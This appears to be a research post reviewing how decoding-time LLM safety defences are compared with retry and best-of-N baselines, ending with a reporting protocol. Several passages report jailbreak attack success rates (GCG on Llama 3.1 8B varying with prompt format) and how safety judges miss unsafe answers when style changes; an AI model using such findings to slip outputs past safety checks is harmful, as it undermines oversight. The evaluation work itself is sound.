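Adding a fixed phrase of a few words made about half of the harmful answers safe, far more than resampling the same stretch did. Also asking for a self-criticism gave a smaller further improvement. The exact wording made little difference, since replacing the apology with "wait" gave 4.44%. The new text seems to work because it interrupts the answer and makes a change of direction natural.

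The self-criticism also reduced waiting, because it needed fewer rollbacks. Judging by the waiting figures, it averaged 0.43 rollbacks per answer, compared with 0.65 for plain redrawing. If every answer that stayed harmful under plain redrawing had used all five tries, those answers would account for about three quarters of its rollbacks. Much of the extra waiting was therefore probably spent on answers that stayed harmful anyway.

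The self-criticism appears in the answer that users read. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the user asks how to find out where someone lives, and the model interrupts itself three times to apologise for its previous suggestions. A retry loop would have discarded those drafts and shown one continuous answer. The quality scores reflect some of this awkwardness, but an average over all answers would mostly hide it because most answers in the test needed no intervention.

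### More retries or a longer buffer

Hu and colleagues also tested two ways of making the self-criticism method safer, both of which increase waiting time. Allowing more retries helped at first, but the share of harmful answers levelled off near 4.5%, even with up to 28 retries. A longer buffer worked much better, reducing the share to around 1% at about 120 waiting tokens, where it was still falling. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

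We would expect this plateau if the remaining failures begin before the buffer. More retries resample only the buffered text and keep the same bad opening, whereas a longer buffer lets the system erase more of that opening. If the buffer were as long as the answer, each rollback would resample the whole answer, and the user would lose the benefit of streaming.

Besides erasing more text, the system intervened more often, which may explain part of the improvement. The number of waiting tokens is the buffer length times one more than the number of rollbacks. The longest buffer in the test was 60 tokens, so 120 waiting tokens means an average of one rollback per answer, more than twice the rate in the main experiment. The retry results are also hard to compare exactly, because Hu and colleagues give the buffer length for that test as 40 tokens in one place and 20 in another.

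The same guard model triggered the rollbacks and judged the final answers. Nearly every answer counted as harmful was therefore one that CARE had failed to repair, and harmful answers that the guard model missed were not counted. If all five interventions fail, CARE continues the answer anyway. Hu and colleagues suggest refusing instead, which would remove most of the remaining answers that this judge counts as harmful but leave those users without an answer.

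The self-criticism experiments did not include redrawing whole answers. Retry-until-pass with up to six attempts, filtered by the same guard model, would be less safe than the self-criticism method only if more than 4.53% of prompts produced six harmful answers in a row. Harmful answers made up 12.28% of single draws, so they would have to be heavily concentrated on a few prompts. That is possible, particularly at a temperature of 0.7. Drawing six complete answers for each BeaverTails prompt would show whether it happens.

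## What makes a comparison with these baselines fair

Hu and colleagues did not test whole-answer retries, and other studies omit this baseline or run it under different conditions from the new method. Choices about compute, scoring, refusals and sampling can each change which method performs better.

### Whole curves at equal cost

A method that beats best-of-4 may lose to best-of-16. Researchers should therefore run the baselines at several values of N, run the new method at several strengths, and plot each one's unsafe rate against its total compute. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much compute is available.

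The baselines need only one set of recorded attempts, however many values of N the graph covers. Suppose a researcher has scored and judged n attempts at a prompt and ranked them by score, with position 1 the lowest. If best-of-N drew N of these attempts at random, the one in position i would win only if the other N − 1 all came from the i − 1 positions below it:

probability that attempt i wins = C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(n, N)

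The estimated unsafe rate is the sum of the unsafe attempts' chances of being selected. With eight recorded attempts and N = 4, best-of-N selects the highest-scoring attempt 50% of the time, the second-highest 28.6% and the third-highest 14.3%. If only the second-highest is unsafe, the estimate is 28.6%.

If the retry-until-pass filter accepts c of the n attempts, the loop returns each accepted attempt with probability [1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)] / c. If it returns none of them, it uses the fallback.

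A fair comparison should count the compute used for every filter call and for any training that the baseline doesn't need. To train the safety estimator for one dataset, Einbinder and colleagues drew 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had another model label all 120,000. Generating that many answers would allow three extra attempts on each of 40,000 prompts. A paper can report training compute separately, since training happens only once. If best-of-N uses the same trained scorer, the training compute counts toward both methods.

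Methods that use equal compute on a set of attacks, as in Qiu and colleagues' comparison, may not use equal compute in practice. A retry loop makes far fewer attempts on ordinary prompts than on attacks, whereas best-of-N always makes N.

### An efficiency score with an arbitrary limit

Qiu and colleagues also combined safety and cost in a single number:

efficiency = ln(limit / TFLOP) / attack success rate

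Here TFLOP is the compute used and the limit is an upper bound that the researcher chooses. The original scores used a limit of 500 for beam search and 100 for tree search. The table shows the scores recalculated for all four configurations under three shared limits.

| Method | TFLOP | Attack success | Limit 100 | Limit 500 | Limit 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, two children | 122 | 78.1% | −0.26 | 1.80 | 5.64 |
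| Beam search, four children | 320 | 56.2% | −2.07 | 0.80 | 6.13 |
| Tree search, no lookahead | 81 | 90.6% | 0.24 | 2.01 | 5.32 |
| Tree search, two-token lookahead | 87 | 87.5% | 0.16 | 2.00 | 5.42 |

At a limit of 500, the least safe configuration scores highest and the safest scores lowest. At 10,000, the order is exactly reversed. The two versions of beam search swap places at a limit of about 3,800, and the two versions of tree search at about 700. When the limit is high, ln(limit / TFLOP) is similar for every method, so the attack success rate decides the ranking, whereas small differences in compute decide it when the limit is low.

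The published scores for beam search and tree search also can't be compared, because their limits differ. Beam search with two children scored 1.80 and tree search without lookahead scored 0.24, but tree search would score 2.01 under the limit used for beam search.

Another problem with the score is that plain sampling, with no intervention, beats all four configurations. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2 TFLOP to read a 100-token prompt and write 32 tokens. Attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time under plain sampling, which gives it a score of about 6 at a limit of 500. It would also come first at the other two limits. Qiu and colleagues' main comparison avoids these problems because it plots attack success against compute directly.

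### The row missing from value-filtered decoding

Einbinder and colleagues introduced value-filtered decoding in May 2026. It aims to make answers safer while leaving the safe ones alone. The value of a partial answer is the probability that the base model would go on to finish it safely, and a small network estimates this from the base model's internal state. For each token, the method works as follows:

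1. Draw a token from the base model and keep it if the estimated value is at least c.
2. Otherwise, draw up to 39 more and keep the first that reaches c.
3. If none does, keep the one with the highest estimate.

If the values were exact, there would be a limit on how often this disturbs an answer that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the base model answers safely with probability p,

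share of safe answers disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − value) / value, as the answer grows. These odds start at (1 − p) / p, and among answers that end safely, their expected next value always equals their current one. By Ville's inequality, a quantity with this property that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting amount. The method steps in only when the odds exceed (1 − c) / c, so the chance that it steps in on an answer that would have ended safely is at most the starting odds divided by this threshold. With c = 0.3, this bound is 4.8% for a prompt with p = 0.9 and 43% for one with p = 0.5. At p = 0.2, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

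Real estimates contain errors, so Einbinder and colleagues set c by calibration. They took the safe answers from a held-out set of 1,000, recorded the lowest estimate each one reached, and chose c so that at most a share α of safe answers would ever fall below c. This works with any estimator, as long as new safe answers resemble the held-out ones. In their tests, the measured share stayed close to α.

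A filter for whole answers can have the same guarantee if its cut-off rejects at most a fraction α of safe answers, so retry-until-pass was a natural baseline. But the three rival steering methods in the main comparison all work token by token: ARGS, controlled decoding (which favours tokens with higher estimates) and a version of CARDS that redraws single tokens instead of segments. The appendices don't add a whole-answer baseline.

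They do contain enough to estimate the missing row. One appendix tests the estimator as a classifier, using its average score over the last quarter of each answer and a cut-off of 0.5. The results for HH-RLHF are consistent with a sample of 700 answers in which the classifier caught 61 of 89 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 18 of 611 safe ones. The table applies these error rates, and those for the other two datasets, to a retry loop with no cap on attempts. It gives two estimates, one assuming that all prompts are alike and the other that redraws are unsafe half the time.

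| | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, base model | 84% | 76% | 86% |
| Safe, value-filtered decoding | 93.5% | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Safe, retries, if prompts are alike (estimate) | 94.2% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Safe, retries, if half of redraws are unsafe (estimate) | 91.7% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| Unchanged by value-filtered decoding | 44% | 12% | 31% |
| First attempt kept by retries (estimate) | 87% | 80% | 90% |

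Retries would probably have been about as safe as the token filter, or a few points less safe, while leaving far more answers unchanged. The token filter checks an answer hundreds of times, and a single brief dip in the estimate is enough to change it, whereas a whole-answer filter checks only once.

This matters because similarity to the base model is the main advantage that Einbinder and colleagues claim over other methods. Value-filtered decoding can still stream its answers, and it keeps the text before the first change, whereas a retry replaces everything. The estimates also combine results from separate samples, and the safety rates for value-filtered decoding have standard errors of nearly two points. Sampling eight answers for each of 500 test prompts would settle the question with 4,000 answers, a thirtieth of the number used to train the estimator on HH-RLHF.

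Another test by Einbinder and colleagues shows the risk of comparing methods at single settings. They added noise to the estimates and compared value-filtered decoding with controlled decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, before they added any noise, 93.5% of answers were safe with value-filtered decoding and 79.5% with controlled decoding. But they ran value-filtered decoding at the strongest of its five settings and controlled decoding at the weakest of its five. They chose this pair to match a threshold in their theory, so the 14-point gap partly reflects the strength of the settings. Their main results are better evidence because they plot all five settings of each method.

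### The same scorer, and a separate judge

A decoding method can look better just because it uses a better scorer. In the HH-RLHF estimate, 5.8% of the retry loop's answers are unsafe if prompts are alike. If the filter accepted half as many unsafe attempts, the figure would fall to 3.0% with no change to the loop. The methods being compared therefore need the same scorer, or scorers as similar as the methods allow. Qiu and colleagues did this well by training SAFFRON-1's scorer to imitate the classifier that best-of-N used.

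The judge has to be a different model, and its mistakes have to affect each system about equally. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 256, or 91.4%. They had revised the judge's instructions to improve agreement with human labels. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the judge was equally accurate on every method's answers.

A safety judge's accuracy can depend on how an answer is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the output's style, could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. An increase that large can reverse the ranking of two systems. If 10% of system A's answers are unsafe and the judge misses 10% of those, A's measured rate is 9.0%. If 12% of system B's answers are unsafe but their style leads the judge to miss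 34% of them, B's measured rate is 7.9%.

Adversarial prompts make judging harder still. A human audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance, on average, on the kinds of text that adversarial testing produces. The audit didn't cover changes caused by defences, but the paper notes that some defences turn unsafe answers into incoherent text, which may make judges even less reliable.

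Token-level steering could have a similar effect, whereas retry-until-pass and best-of-N return the base model's text unchanged. However, best-of-N favors answers that the scorer overrates, and a judge similar to the scorer may overrate them too. The best check is to have people label a sample of answers from each system without knowing which system wrote them.

### Counting refusals

Suppose two systems each answer the same 100 requests. System A falls back on a fixed refusal, and system B answers more often.

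| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, useful answers | 50 | 85 |
| Refusals | 46 | 9 |
| Unsafe answers | 4 | 6 |
| Unsafe rate, counting refusals as safe | **4.0%** | 6.0% |
| Failure rate, counting refusals as failures | 50.0% | **15.0%** |
| Unsafe rate, leaving refusals out | 7.4% | **6.6%** |

System A is ahead only if refusals count as safe. Leaving refusals out also means comparing the two systems on different prompts, since a system that refuses all the difficult requests is scored only on the easy ones.

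A refusal is usually right for a dangerous request and wrong for a harmless one, so researchers should use both kinds of prompt and report the three counts for each. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends harmless prompts that are likely to mislead a model, such as a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. It notes that these tests take little compute because each prompt needs only one answer.

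A separate helpfulness score doesn't fully solve the problem. Einbinder and colleagues told their helpfulness judge to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even when that meant assisting with a crime, and to count refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful. On HH-RLHF, moving from the weakest setting to the strongest raised the share of safe answers from 83% to 96% and lowered the share of helpful ones from 50% to 42%. Some of that apparent loss comes from replacing dangerous help with refusals. The share of answers that are both safe and helpful would be more informative, especially on harmless requests.

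### Matching the sampling settings

Zhang and colleagues' baseline Gemma model gave unsafe answers more than twice as often at a temperature of 1 as with greedy decoding. A new method that decodes greedily could therefore appear to prevent more than half of the unsafe answers when compared with a baseline sampled at a temperature of 1, even if the method itself had no effect.

Some steering methods also change how tokens are selected. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues tested, ARGS adds a weighted safety estimate to the probability of each likely token and always picks the token with the highest total. As the weight approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding. Comparing ARGS with sampled answers therefore measures the effect of switching from sampling to greedy decoding as well as the effect of the safety estimate. A simple control is to run the new method at zero strength and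 check that its unsafe rate matches the base model's.

Sampling also makes each measurement noisier. Larsen compared the label from one answer with the result from many answers to the same prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two agreed 98.7% of the time with greedy decoding but only 90.3% at a temperature of 1. Using three answers per prompt at that temperature raised agreement only to about 95%.

Less visible settings can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for strings of tokens that break a model's safety training, on Llama 3.1 8B. With Meta's recommended prompt format, the attack succeeded 77% of the time. Switching to a widely used software library's default format raised this to 85%, storing the weights at lower precision reduced it to 71%, and removing the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reduced it to 47%. These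 differences are as large as many reported improvements, so researchers should rerun the baselines in their own set-up instead of copying figures from another paper.

### Test prompts and answer length

Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained on one dataset and tested on the same or similar data will appear more robust than it is. The same applies to trained scorers. If a new method uses a scorer trained for the test dataset and best-of-N uses a general-purpose filter, part of the difference in their results comes from the training data. Testing both methods on a dataset that neither scorer was trained on would show how large that part is.

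A short length limit can hide unsafe answers. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, someone asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town. The base model writes more than 32 tokens about authorisation and the law before it starts a step-by-step guide, and the judge labels the full answer unsafe. Under the 32-token limit that Qiu and colleagues used, the same answer would probably have counted as safe. A short limit therefore favours any method that produces cautious openings, even if the rest of the answer is unsafe.

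### How much of the difference is chance

Suppose a system gives 25 unsafe answers to 500 prompts, a rate of 5%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 3.4% to 7.3%, so the upper end is more than twice the lower.

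Many tests are much smaller. Beyer and colleagues found that common sets of harmful prompts contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them, often without explaining how they chose them. With 75 successful attacks on 150 prompts, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 42% to 58%. For Qiu and colleagues' beam search with four children, which appears to have been tested on 32 prompts, the interval around 56.2% is 39% to 72%.

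The larger SAFFRON-1 test holds up better, although the paper doesn't report error bars. On the 200 Ai2 Refusals prompts, SAFFRON-1's attack success rate was 11 percentage points lower than best-of-32's. The separate intervals for the two rates overlap slightly (12.9% to 23.4% for SAFFRON-1 and 22.7% to 35.1% for best-of-32), but the interval for the difference is 2.8 to 19.2 points, which excludes zero. Researchers should calculate the interval for the difference directly, because overlapping error bars don't rule out a real difference.

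Running both systems on the same prompts can make the comparison more precise. Suppose A gives 25 unsafe answers to 500 prompts and B gives 40. As separate samples, the difference of 3 points has an interval from just below zero to 6.1 points. Now suppose that 15 prompts produced unsafe answers from both systems, 10 only from A and 25 only from B. The shared failures don't affect the difference, so its standard error is

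√(10 + 25 − (25 − 10)²/500) / 500 = 1.2 points

and the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 5.3 points.

Adding prompts helps more than adding answers per prompt, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.3, ten answers to each of 500 prompts are worth only about 5,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 1,350, independent answers. Tests must be especially large when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 2%, a researcher needs about 2,300 prompts for each system if the samples are separate.

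### A protocol for reporting a comparison

1. **Fix the set-up.** Use the same base model, prompt format, system message, temperature and length limit for every method, and let answers finish. Run the new method at zero strength to check that it reproduces the base model's unsafe rate.
2. **Choose two sets of prompts.** Use at least 500 harmful or adversarial prompts and 500 harmless ones, including some that look dangerous. Keep both sets out of training and tuning, and publish the exact lists.
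3. **Record the baseline attempts.** Draw 32 attempts per prompt from the base model, then score and judge all of them. This gives the curves for best-of-N and retry-until-pass up to N = 16.
4. **Share the scorer.** Give the baselines the new method's scorer, or the whole-answer classifier from which it was trained. Set every threshold on separate prompts.
5. **Vary the new method's strength.** Run at least five settings, with several answers per prompt at each, and plot them all.
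6. **Check the judge.** Use a judge from a different model family from the scorer. Have people label 200 answers from each system without knowing their source, and report missed unsafe answers separately from false alarms.
7. **Count every outcome.** For both sets of prompts, report useful safe answers, refusals, errors and unsafe answers. State what the system returns when no attempt passes.
8. **Report the full cost.** List generated tokens, filter calls, total compute, and the median and 95th-percentile waits. Give these for ordinary prompts as well as attacks, and report training separately.
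9. **Give intervals for differences.** Compare systems prompt by prompt. Calculate 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, so that several answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence.
10. **Release the records.** Publish the scores and verdicts for every attempt, and the text where it is safe to do so, so that other researchers can add a missing baseline without generating everything again.
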